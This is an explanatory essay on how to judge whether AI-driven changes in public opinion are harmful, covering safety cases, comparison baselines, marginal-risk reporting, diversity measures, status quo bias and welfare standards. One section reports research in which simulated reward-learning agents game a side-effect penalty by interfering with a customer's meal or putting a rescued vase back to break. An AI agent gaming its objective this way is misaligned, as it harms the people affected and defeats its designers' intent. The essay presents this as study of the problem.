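# How to judge whether society-wide changes caused by AI are harmful or benign

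## What a society-wide safety claim is and why it needs a baseline

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok answer questions and draft text for very many people. At that scale, they may affect individual users and also the population as a whole, including which beliefs are common, how much opinions differ, and how newspapers, courts and parliaments work. Anyone who calls such a system safe for society is making a population-level claim, which evidence from a single user or answer cannot confirm. Such claims are hard to judge because people who accept the same facts about a change can disagree about whether it is harmful.

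### A dispute about chatbots and opinion

In March 2026, several writers described a similar tendency in chatbots and drew opposite lessons from it. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested whether the most widely used chatbots push political opinion in a particular direction, using tens of thousands of answers to questions about policy and society. The answers came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, according to *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. Burn-Murdoch had already used the same data to show that the radical left and radical right are over-represented among people who post on social media.

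All the chatbots he tested moved people away from the most extreme positions and towards moderate ones closer to expert opinion. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, drew conversations towards the centre-right, which moved most people to the right but hardline conservatives towards the middle. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek drew them towards the centre-left about as strongly. The pattern held after he allowed for partisans' different choices of chatbot and for sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with their users.

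The "people" in this test were simulations. According to a hostile review by the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch had language models play users, gave half of them opinions drawn from the survey, and had them discuss political subjects with the chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of the user's starting position (80%) and the chatbot's answer (20%).

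If that description is right, the formula produces some of the narrowing by itself. If *x* is the user's starting position and *m* is the chatbot's answer on the same scale, the new position is 0.8*x* + 0.2*m*. If the chatbot gives everyone the same answer, the distance between any two users shrinks by a fifth, whatever the chatbot's politics. If it adapts to its users, so that its answers to two people are half as far apart as the people are, the distance shrinks by a tenth. Random variation aside, opinions spread out only when the chatbot's answers are further apart than the users' own positions. We can therefore learn something from the test about where chatbots' answers fall on the scale, but much less about how far real people would move.

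Rosen-Birch makes a related complaint about the 20%. He writes that it came from research on chatbots instructed to persuade people, which is not how most people encounter them, and that a language model's change of position is poor evidence of a human's. The historian Stephen Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, cites research on real users in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, in which people who discussed political issues with chatbots tended to moderate their views. That supports the direction of Burn-Murdoch's result but not its size.

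The favourable reading comes mainly from Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, who published the essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" on 3 March. He argues that social media moved influence away from experts and editors and towards the mass of users. Chris Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes Williams's description of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) as "a technocratising force" that moves influence back. Williams's reason is that AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level help to everybody, and heavily partisan or false answers would lose them customers, damage their reputation and perhaps get them sued.

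Williams adds that a chatbot can address a person's specific doubts patiently and without condescension, which no broadcaster could do. According to the news site Hvylya, he compares the result to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, expert bodies that would gather the facts for citizens and policymakers.

He concludes that chatbots are a corrective to social media, but he concedes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that a technology that pulls people towards it might reduce epistemic diversity, the variety of beliefs and ways of inquiring in a society. He calls his thesis "highly speculative" and, as Hvylya reports, says that its strongest support is his own experience of comparing chatbots' answers with other sources. In a later interview with Yascha Mounk, *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, he spoke of enormous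 uncertainty at almost every level of the subject.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, treat a similar pull towards the centre as a danger. According to Julia Grimmett's article from their university, *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, they warn in the version published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on 11 March that unchecked standardization could reduce humanity's collective wisdom and ability to adapt.

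The argument begins with training. A language model learns to predict the next fragment of text, so it favours likely continuations over unusual ones. Its training text over-represents English-speaking, wealthy and Western populations, so its defaults reflect those populations. People who write and think with the model then pick up these patterns and spread them through their own writing.

Sourati and colleagues support this with experiments on particular tasks. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) found that Indian participants who wrote about subjects such as food with an AI's help wrote essays more like those of Americans. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found that people who used ChatGPT came up with more ideas, but less varied ones. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that AI help can make communication more efficient and that the field lacks studies following users over years. Their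 warning about society is therefore extrapolated from short tasks, just as Burn-Murdoch's optimism is extrapolated from simulated conversations.

The two camps largely agree that the pull is toward a centre, but Williams thinks that centre is mostly expert knowledge, while Sourati and colleagues think it is mostly the outlook of dominant groups. They also disagree about the value of the variety that might be lost. Mihm holds both views. He compares chatbots to the American television networks of the 1950s and 1960s, which gave most people the same news. He writes that this arrangement worked well against polarization but also pushed dissenting voices to the margins.

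### Safety cases and their limits

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. People who assess AI systems have borrowed the form from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil.

In a simple invented example, the claim is that a factory's metal press is acceptably safe for trained operators on one production line. The acceptability criterion, the stated limit that the risk must stay within for the claim to hold, is one serious hand injury per ten million operating hours. The argument is that the press can only crush a hand that is under it as it closes, and that a light beam across the opening stops the machine whenever something interrupts the beam. The evidence consists of test runs in which the press stopped in time, failure records for the beam, and inspection logs showing that nobody has disabled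 it. An assessor who doubts the claim can challenge a specific part of this case, for example by asking whether a hand can reach in from the side or whether the limit is too lax.

Now suppose a developer wants to claim that its chatbot is acceptably safe for the range of opinion in a country. The first difficulty is choosing a criterion. Everyone counts a crushed hand as harm, and the ideal number of them is zero, but there is no such ideal for the range of opinion. A country would be in trouble if its citizens disagreed about everything or agreed about everything, and it is far from obvious where between the two the limits should go.

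Unlike an injury, a loss of variety may also have no victim to report it. Even if every user changed her mind for reasons she would defend, and every answer she read was accurate, the population may have lost the dissenters who would have caught a shared mistake. Sourati and colleagues cite a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) that when everyone converges on the same algorithm, the overall quality of decisions can fall, even if that algorithm is the best one available. A developer who checked the chatbot's answers one at a time could miss this loss.

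Exposure is also harder to determine. The factory's managers know who worked at the press, but people who never open a chatbot still read text that others wrote with one. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, researchers found that AI writing suggestions can shift people's views even when they ignore the suggestions, so a count of accepted suggestions would understate the influence. Some writers conclude that a safety case cannot cover harms to society.

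### Three questions and two baselines

Part of the difficulty comes from confusing three questions: whether something in society has changed, whether AI caused the change, and whether the change is bad. Each needs its own evidence. For example, opinion might converge after a war or a pandemic without any chatbot's influence, and a chatbot might cause a large change that almost everyone welcomes.

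Most of the evidence in the dispute supports only part of a society-wide claim. For example, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a study done before Sweden's 2026 election. Researchers had six language models write nearly 150,000 texts on 107 political issues and compared the texts with the parties' positions. Five models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok did not on migration, crime and gender. When the researchers told a model to argue for or against a proposal, it largely did so.

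The study gives a good picture of what the models write by default, which is relevant to what they could cause, but it did not measure Swedish opinion. One of the researchers, Bastiaan Bruinsma, names the effect of the answers on how people vote as a subject for later work. The experiment with Indian writers comes closer to showing a cause, but only for a set of essays. Sourati and colleagues also report a fall in the variety of style on Reddit, which they can associate with AI use but do not prove that AI caused.

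However much of this evidence an assessor has, judging whether a change is bad also requires two other things, both called "baselines". A comparison baseline is the state of affairs with which the assessor compares the present, such as the past or a projected world without the AI system. This comparison gives the size and direction of the change. A normative baseline is the standard for deciding whether the change is a harm, an improvement or neither.

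Mihm's history of American media illustrates the difference between disagreeing about a baseline and disagreeing about values. The United States had 82 national cable networks in 1992 and 174 in 1998, while a generation earlier most viewers had three or four broadcasters. Someone who compares the age of chatbots with 1998 sees a return towards common sources of information, but someone who compares it with the 1960s may see no narrowing at all. They could settle this by agreeing on a year. But two people who both choose 1998 may still disagree about whether the change is harmful, because one values a shared stock of facts and the other a hearing for unpopular views, and more data on cable networks would not resolve that.

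A safety claim that leaves out either baseline is incomplete. For example, "The chatbot has not harmed public debate" has no definite meaning until its author says what public debate would have been like without the chatbot and what would count as harm.

### Words that carry a verdict

Many terms in this area already imply a judgment about whether a change is harmful. The clearest example is "homogenization", which strictly means convergence that comes from a shared influence rather than from shared reasons or evidence. A writer who uses it in this sense has already ruled out that people converged because they learned something. "Erosion" means institutional change that weakens an institution's purposes or accountability, so a writer who calls a change erosion has already judged it.

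Words of praise also imply a judgment about how things were before. "Depolarizing" suggests that opinions were too far apart, and "corrective" suggests an earlier error. Mihm observes that the public has learned to associate the word "fringe" with something bad.

| Word | What it adds to the bare change | Neutral substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | A shared influence, not shared reasons, caused it | Convergence: a fall in the spread of beliefs, values or expressions |
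| Depolarization | The earlier spread was too wide | Convergence, with the measure named |
| Erosion | The institution serves its purposes less well | Change in a named rule, practice or power |
| Reform | The institution serves its purposes better | Change in a named rule, practice or power |
| Fringe, extreme | The view is not worth holding | A view that a stated share of people hold |

For gradual change of any kind, "drift" will do, provided it carries no verdict on whether the change is good or bad.

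"Centre" and "moderate" need particular care because they look like measurements. Burn-Murdoch bases the centre on Americans' answers, the Swedish researchers place it between the parties in one parliament, and Sourati and colleagues treat it as whatever is most common in the training text. A chatbot might be near the middle of one of these scales and far from the middle of another. Rosen-Birch disputes that Grok belongs on the centre-right at all. Anyone reporting that a system "moves people to the centre" should therefore name the scale and the population used to set its midpoint.

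### An invented survey

In this invented example, a yearly survey places a country's adults on a scale from 0 to 100. Analysts track the standard deviation of the answers, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. This spread had been rising by 1 point a year and stood at 24 when people across the country adopted an AI assistant. Three years later, it was 18.

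A neutral report would be that the standard deviation fell by 6 points in the three years after adoption. One newspaper could describe this as a divided nation coming together and another as a loss of diversity in thought, and both would have the number right. Even the 6 depends on the choice of baseline. If the earlier trend had continued, the standard deviation would now be 27, and measured against that projection the fall is 9 points.

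The figure of 18 also doesn't show how people moved. Every adult could have moved a quarter of the way towards the average, or most could have stayed put while those at the two ends moved a long way towards the middle. The example also leaves open what the scale measures, and most people would react differently to convergence on whether a vaccine is safe than on how much a country should spend on its army.

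Suppose the assistant's developer had written a safety case before release that required the spread not to fall below 20. The assistant has now failed that requirement. The developer may well reply that 20 was arbitrary, and whoever defends the limit will have to explain what condition of the country it was based on and what is worse about life at 18.

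## Choosing what to compare the present with

In the invented country, the spread of opinion was 24 when people adopted the assistant and 18 three years later. The developer and its critics can't usefully argue about the limit of 20 until they agree on what to compare the 18 with. They could choose the country's past, a projection of its present without the assistant, the people who don't use the assistant, an ideal, or whatever the assistant replaced. The size of the change depends on which they choose, and under one of these comparisons the spread has risen instead of fallen.

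### The survey against several baselines

In this invented example, the spread had also been rising for ten years before adoption, from 14, and a fifth of adults never took up the assistant. Today the spread is 21.5 among these non-users and 17 among users. If both groups have the same average opinion, the spread for the whole country is about 18.

| Comparison baseline | Spread | Difference today | Claim that the difference supports |
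|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years before adoption | 14 | 4 higher | People disagree more than when the rise began |
| The day of adoption | 24 | 6 lower | People disagree less than when the assistant arrived |
| The earlier trend, continued | 27 | 9 lower | People disagree less than they would have if the trend had gone on |
| Non-users today | 21.5 | 4.5 lower among users | Users disagree less than non-users |

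Past conditions have the advantage of having been measured. But an assessor who compares the present with the day of adoption includes the effects of everything else that happened in the three years since, including any war or election. The result also depends on the date chosen. Six years before adoption the spread of opinion was 18, so the developer could truthfully say that opinion is as varied now as it was then. A safety case should therefore fix the date before anyone sees the results.

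The projected trend comes closer to what most people mean by the assistant's effect, because the country would have changed even without it. However, nobody can observe whether the trend would have continued. If the rise would have slowed to half a point a year without the assistant, the projected spread would now be 25.5, and the fall measured from it would be 7.5 points instead of 9. The trend also could not continue forever, because the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 100 cannot exceed 50, which it reaches when half the population is at each end. A rise of one point a year would reach that limit 26 years after adoption.

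Suppose the safety case had allowed a fall of up to 7 points. The developer passes if the fall is measured from the day of adoption, which gives 6, and fails if it is measured against the trend, which gives 9. The 6 is the relevant figure for someone who cares how much disagreement the country has, whatever reduced it. The 9 is relevant to a claim about what the assistant did, provided that the trend would have continued and that nothing else narrowed opinion in those years. A developer who promises that its product won't narrow opinion by more than 7 points is making a claim about the product's effect, so the promise has to be checked against the trend.

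Non-users are a useful comparison group because they live through the same wars and elections as users. But people who avoid chatbots may have held unusual opinions all along, which would make the 4.5-point gap larger than the assistant's effect. Analysts can correct for this by comparing how much each group changed, if they surveyed the same people before adoption. It is harder to correct for the assistant's influence on non-users, who still read what others write with it. If it has narrowed their opinions too, the gap is smaller than its effect. This comparison also becomes impossible once everyone uses the assistant.

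The present can also be compared with an ideal state, such as a population in which everyone has weighed the best evidence. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) use a modest baseline of this kind in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*. They ask how much of the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning a model offers its users, and found that leading models often returned to a small, standard part of it. An ideal is the only baseline that lets an assessor criticise the past as well as the present. But every real society falls short of an ideal, so any system can look harmful by comparison, even one that improved matters. An ideal also depends on a view of what is good, so it is partly a normative baseline.

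### At least as good as what it replaces

Safety engineers often compare a new system with the existing one. French transport regulators have a rule for this called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), which *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) translates as "globally at least as good". Under this rule, a new railway must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. "Globally" means that engineers may accept more risk from one hazard, such as doors, if they reduce the risk from another, such as collisions, by at least as much.

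GAMAB requires a new system to be globally at least as good as the one it replaces. For railways, this avoids an argument about how much risk is tolerable in the abstract, because passengers already accept the existing trains. It works because operators have long accident records and can add up deaths from door accidents and collisions. There is no common unit for the effects of a chatbot that makes people's beliefs somewhat more accurate and somewhat more alike, so nobody can say whether it is globally as good as the newspapers and search engines it displaces.

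The rule also depends on the quality of the old system. Evaluators often lack correct answers to check either the old system or its AI replacement against, especially for long-standing systems "deemed safe by convention" (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025). *MARIA* proposes that evaluators instead compare the new process with the old one, which they can do without knowing which answers are right.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of such a comparison in a safety case for evaluating tenders, the bids that companies submit for a contract. Pairs made up of an AI system and a human judged 200 synthetic cases and were compared with pairs of humans. The AI–human pairs were inconsistent 0.2% less often, and the safety case's conclusion is that the new process is no worse and slightly better. But 0.2% of 200 cases is less than one case, so I would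 accept only "no worse".

Even a large gain in consistency wouldn't show that the evaluators chose the right bids. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result about shared algorithms suggests that greater consistency could even make society worse off, because a firm whose bids one system undervalued would lose at every ministry that used that system.

### Three baselines in research on side effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, faced the same choice in a much simpler setting. They wanted to stop an AI agent, here a program that learns by earning rewards, from damaging its surroundings while it does a task. For example, an agent that carries a box across a room shouldn't break a vase on the way. Its designers can't list everything that it should leave alone, so they subtract a general penalty from its reward:

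total reward = *r* − *β* × *d*(*s*, *s′*)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the present state of the surroundings, *s′* is the baseline state, *d* measures how far *s* is from *s′*, and *β* sets how much side effects count. The researchers tried three choices of *s′* in small simulated worlds.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. In one simulation, an agent is penalized for permanent departures from that state. A conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant is carrying a dish to a hungry customer, who will eat it unless the agent intervenes. Because eating the sushi can't be undone, the agent avoids the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this fault interference.

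A natural remedy is the inaction baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats in that state too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another simulation, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, a fault called offsetting.

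The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized for each action only once, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue. In its plain form, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at that step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by projecting both states forward, with the agent inactive in each, and comparing the two futures. Combined with a suitable measure of distance, this avoided the faults they tested for, though they don't claim to have solved the problem.

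Similar faults arise in a safety case for a chatbot. A developer that must keep public opinion where it was at launch has a reason to hold back changes that people would have made anyway. A developer that must match a world without the chatbot has a reason to undo the chatbot's good effects. For example, if the chatbot had talked people out of a false belief about vaccines, the developer would score better if the belief returned. Comparing each year with the one before avoids both problems but can miss slow effects, such as those on children who learn to write with a chatbot and reach adulthood ten years later.

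"Doing nothing" is also hard to define. Krakovna and colleagues mention one version in which nobody ever switches the agent on and another in which it is present but takes no action. For a chatbot, doing nothing might mean that the developer never released it, or that it declines to discuss politics. It might also mean that the developer never released it and customers used a rival's chatbot instead, in which case the world without the product would look much like the world with it.

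### Baselines that move with each release

AI developers face this last problem when they assess marginal risk, the risk a new system adds beyond a chosen baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, describes two baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the models already available that enable the most risk. The paper reviewed safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

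A post-AI baseline suits decisions about a single release because it isolates what that release would change. When developers use it repeatedly, though, small increases in risk can accumulate. Suppose a developer may release any model that raises the risk of some harm by no more than 2% over its existing level, and each of ten successive models raises it by 1.5%. Every model passes, but the increases compound, so the risk ends about 16% above its original level (1.015¹⁰ ≈ 1.16). With a pre-AI baseline, the second model would have failed because it would have brought the total rise to about 3% (1.015² ≈ 1.03).

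The same thing could have happened in the invented country. If the developer updated its assistant every three months and each version narrowed the spread by half a point, twelve versions would account for the whole 6-point fall. Yet each version would comply with a rule that no version may narrow the spread by more than one point.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. A 2% limit on the increase from each release could therefore be strict for a rare harm and very loose for a common one.

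Rival developers can also shift the baseline. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in their safety frameworks to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is defensible, because a company may achieve little by withholding dangerous help that anyone can get from a rival's model.

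Williams and colleagues object that a company may not know how capable a rival's model is or how well the rival protects it. They add that some harms grow with the number of users, so another unsafe product increases the total. This second objection applies strongly to changes in opinion. A second chatbot with the same leanings gives nobody a new ability, but it may bring those leanings to millions more people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the related worry that if companies count systems they expect competitors to release in the comparison, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

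A serious contribution to a risk can look small when others contribute to the same risk. *Marginal risk is BS*, a LessWrong post, criticizes the concept of marginal risk for justifying unacceptable risk-taking. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing the same harm. Any two of them together have a 96% chance of causing it (1 − 0.2²), and all three have a 99.2% chance (1 − 0.2³). Each developer can therefore correctly say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points to the risk from the other two, but that doesn't make any of them safe.

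A fixed pre-AI baseline avoids these problems, but someone has to estimate it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does so from the historical frequency of similar events, past cases and expert judgment. It notes that the approach applies differently to scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, which have no pre-AI risk to start from. Public opinion has only a partial baseline, because surveys done before chatbots cover only the questions people thought to ask.

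People may also forget the earlier state. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal and measures losses from there. The next generation starts with lower stocks and treats those as normal. To show what scientists had stopped expecting, Pauly cited a colleague's grandfather, who complained in the 1920s about bluefin tuna tangling his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden.

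People who grow up with chatbots could likewise take whatever variety of opinion they find as normal. Unlike the developer who selects a post-AI baseline, they would not have chosen theirs, so reading a safety policy would not reveal the mistake. To correct this mistake in fisheries, Pauly proposed treating old anecdotes as data. For opinion, it would help to preserve surveys, essays and newspapers from before AI adoption, and to continue asking the same survey questions.

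### Chatbots against a search engine

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) shows with real data how much the choice of comparison matters. The study tested 27 language models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, including general subjects such as nuclear weapons and marriage, and events and public figures from 12 countries. For each topic, it used 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay, adapted from real users' requests.

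The researchers used a language model to break the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million separate claims and then grouped claims with the same meaning. If *pᵢ* is the share of claims in group *i*, their measure of variety, the Hill–Shannon diversity, is

*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Ecologists use the same formula to measure the variety of species. If a model makes four different claims equally often, *D* is 4. If one claim makes up 70% of what it writes and the other three 10% each, *D* is about 2.6, because most readers would repeatedly see the same claim. A model with twice the score is in effect twice as varied.

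The researchers compared the variety of the models' answers with that of up to forty web pages per topic from a Google search. GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621 on average, and search scored 3,110. The researchers think the true gap is at least this large because they could not sample the search results as fully as the models' answers. Models that answered from their training alone scored far lower, about 940 on average. Letting models consult search results first raised that average by about 660.

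Even the headline percentage depends on the baseline. Google search scored 3,110 for variety and GPT-5 scored 2,621, so search was 18.7% more varied than GPT-5. As a share of Google's score, the gap is about 15.7%. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) nonetheless reports that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7% less varied information than Google.

The study's result is encouraging when newer models are compared with earlier ones. Variety rose from one generation to the next in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, and it rose most with GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. A developer could therefore cite the study as evidence of improvement, and a critic could cite it as evidence that people who switch from search to chatbots will meet a narrower range of claims. Both would be right about the numbers, and which comparison is relevant depends on whether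 the question is if developers are making progress or what happens when a chatbot replaces search.

It is less clear that a chatbot replaces forty pages of search results. Few people read forty pages about the Falklands War, and some chatbot users would otherwise have asked a friend or not looked for an answer at all. The study concerns what people see in aggregate, so it is evidence about the range of material available to a population. It doesn't show whether one person who reads a chatbot's answer meets fewer claims than one who opens the top two results.

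Search results aren't a pre-AI baseline either. Wright and colleagues searched on 1 January 2026, when some web pages already contained AI-written text, and they note that search companies are moving towards AI-generated answers. If AI has already made the web more uniform, the gap between GPT-5 and search understates how much variety has been lost since 2022. They also searched from the United States, which may explain why consulting search results added more variety to answers about American topics than to answers about some other countries.

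The formula also counts false claims the same as true ones, so a varied set of claims isn't necessarily accurate. A model that always dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1989 makes one claim, while a model that sometimes says 1988 or 1991 makes three and scores higher. Errors like these, or irrelevant pages, may explain part of the search results' lead.

The same doubt applies to the finding that smaller models gave more varied answers than larger ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models repeat themselves because they memorise more, but smaller models may also make more mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that diversity needs to be weighed alongside factuality and relevance. Counting only valid answers, as Kirsten and colleagues propose, would exclude the wrong dates, but on disputed subjects someone would have to decide which answers are valid.

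### Checking for a preference for what exists

Several of these baselines treat the present or the recent past as special, and people tend to prefer an arrangement because it exists. In an experiment described in *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large, nationally representative sample rated the same town layout, which favoured cycling and walking over driving. Some participants read that the layout was planned, and others that it was already in place. Those told it was planned rated it lower, and this difference was larger than the effect on ratings of being a cyclist or a regular driver.

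The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006), an article about whether people should enhance their intelligence. If someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad, the test is to ask them whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If they say yes, they need to explain why the present level is best. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

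Suppose a critic in the invented country says that a fall in the spread from 24 to 18 is harmful. To apply the test, we ask whether a rise to 30 would have been harmful too. If the critic says yes, they need to explain why 24 is the right amount of disagreement, when all that sets it apart is that it was the figure on the day the assistant was introduced. The developer also needs to justify 24 if it claims that its product is safe because nothing has changed.

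There may be a good reason to prefer the present level of something. A society may have adapted its institutions to a certain level of disagreement, for example by building its parliament around two parties, or the change itself may be disruptive or hard to undo. Bostrom and Ord allow for such reasons, and they suggest a double reversal test to separate the harms of transition from status quo bias. In their example, a chemical in the water supply threatens to lower people's intelligence, and the population takes a treatment that exactly offsets it. The chemical later disappears, so the treatment will now raise intelligence above its old level. Few people would want to bring it back down, and anyone who wouldn't must explain why they opposed raising it in the first place.

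If a propaganda campaign had widened the spread of opinion in the survey by 6 points while the assistant narrowed it by 6, the spread would have stayed at 24. When the campaign ended, the spread would fall to 18 unless the country switched off the assistant. Someone who would leave the assistant running has reason to doubt their objection to the fall in the original example.

However, the test only shifts the burden of explanation to the critic. It doesn't identify the best level, and a critic who explains why 24 is better than both 18 and 30 has passed it. It also requires a quantity that can go up or down, such as the spread of opinion. It doesn't work for "public debate", which could change in many ways at once. Finally, a narrower spread might be bad because a few companies caused it, and asking about a wider spread doesn't address that objection.

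An assessor who asks a chatbot for help with this judgment may reintroduce status quo bias. *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo, tested six chatbots on 24 policy dilemmas. Each dilemma set cuts in emissions against animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. The researchers varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and described each policy once as new and once as already in force, which produced 4,800 prompts for each chatbot. The paper appeared in *Environmental Research Communications*, and ScholarPeer reported on it in October 2026 in *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo*.

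In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. One chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but advised keeping it when the prompt described it as an existing policy. Overall, the chatbots recommended a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new.

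The published summary figure is an odds ratio of 7.5, which Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reported as "7.5 times more likely". The recommendation was about twice as likely (70% versus 34%). Odds divide the chance that an event happens by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio exaggerates differences between common events. The two averages give an odds ratio of about 4.5 (0.70/0.30 divided by 0.34/0.66), and the 7.5 probably comes from a statistical model that compares the dilemmas one by one. The choice of chatbot accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so asking a different one would probably not help much.

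The bias favoured existing policies whether they helped or hurt the climate. The chatbots showed no strong sign of it when giving advice on recipes and home heating, so it may not affect every kind of question. But PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes other research in which language models were more likely than people to endorse inaction in moral dilemmas, even when acting might have helped more people.

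Chatbots may also have outdated information about the present. Wynes told Anthropocene Magazine that, in almost every region, the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people there bought them. He and his colleagues suggest that the training data lag behind. A chatbot's bias towards the status quo might therefore favour conditions from a few years ago.

Status quo bias can be useful, so the researchers don't propose removing it from the models. They advise people who use chatbots in this way to word their prompts with the bias in mind. An assessor who asks whether a spread of 18 is worse than one of 24 should ask twice, once with 18 described as the current state and once with 24, and should not rely on the answer if it changes.

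## Choosing the standard by which a change counts as harm

Even if the developer and its critics agree to compare today's spread of 18 with the 24 on the day of adoption, they still need a reason to call the difference good, bad or neither. Definitions of a well-behaved AI system often don't give one. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, describe one view of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as they should) on which a system fails if its outputs create or worsen "undesirable societal trends". An assessor then has to judge the system against "some external normative standard", which the definition doesn't supply.

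The six main candidates are welfare, capabilities, rights, fair procedure, freedom from domination, and diversity. To use any of them, an assessor needs a metric, which specifies what to measure, and a rule, which specifies how much of it there should be and for whom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* draws this distinction for theories of justice, and it also applies to safety cases. The developer's limit of 20 had a metric (the standard deviation) and a rule (not below 20), but nobody had explained why either was good.

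### Standards about people's lives

On a welfare standard, a change is harmful if it makes people's lives go worse for them. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines wellbeing as what is good for someone in itself, unlike wealth, which is good only for what it brings. It adds that every plausible ethical view gives wellbeing some weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes welfarism as the stronger view that nothing else has value.

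The spread of opinion does not directly measure welfare. An assessor would need to compare how users' lives have gone with how they would have gone without the assistant, and the right measure depends on the theory of wellbeing. Hedonists look at pleasant and unpleasant experience, desire theorists at whether people get what they want, and objective list theorists at goods such as knowledge and friendship, whether or not people enjoy them. Suppose families quarrel less about politics since the assistant arrived but understand their opponents' reasons less well. A hedonist would probably call that an improvement, but an objective list theorist who counts understanding as a good might not.

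The economist Amartya Sen objects that people adjust their preferences to what they can get. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum sets out his argument that women who have always had second-class status may report being satisfied with it, so a standard based on satisfaction favours the status quo. Users who no longer come across unusual opinions may likewise not miss them, and a satisfaction survey would not reveal a problem. A defender of welfare can reply that this objection defeats only theories that take people's present feelings or wishes at face value. That is true, but the defender then has to list what is good for people and justify the list.

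Sen's alternative is to look at capabilities, what people are actually able to do and be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* separates these from functionings, the things people in fact do and are. Its example is a bicycle, which provides mobility only to someone who has learned to ride, has usable roads and is allowed by custom to cycle. In the same way, an internet full of dissenting essays gives people the capability to consider a minority view only if they can find the essays, follow the argument and repeat it without being punished. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), Nussbaum describes a capability as a combination of "internal formation with external possibility" and uses freedom of speech as an example.

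An assessor could measure this by testing whether a sample of adults can find and explain a good argument against the popular answer to a public question. People who can do this and still agree with the majority have lost nothing by this standard, so the spread could fall from 24 to 18, or much further, without harm.

Sen has been reluctant to say which capabilities matter most. Nussbaum thinks this leaves his approach too vague, because some freedoms are trivial, some are bad and some restrict others. She proposes ten central capabilities, based on an idea of human dignity, which each society can specify further. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) interprets her as saying that removing any of them from the list would violate dignity. Critics could call any such list paternalistic. Nussbaum replies that hers protects opportunities and leaves people to decide whether to use them,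 though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some paternalism may be unavoidable.
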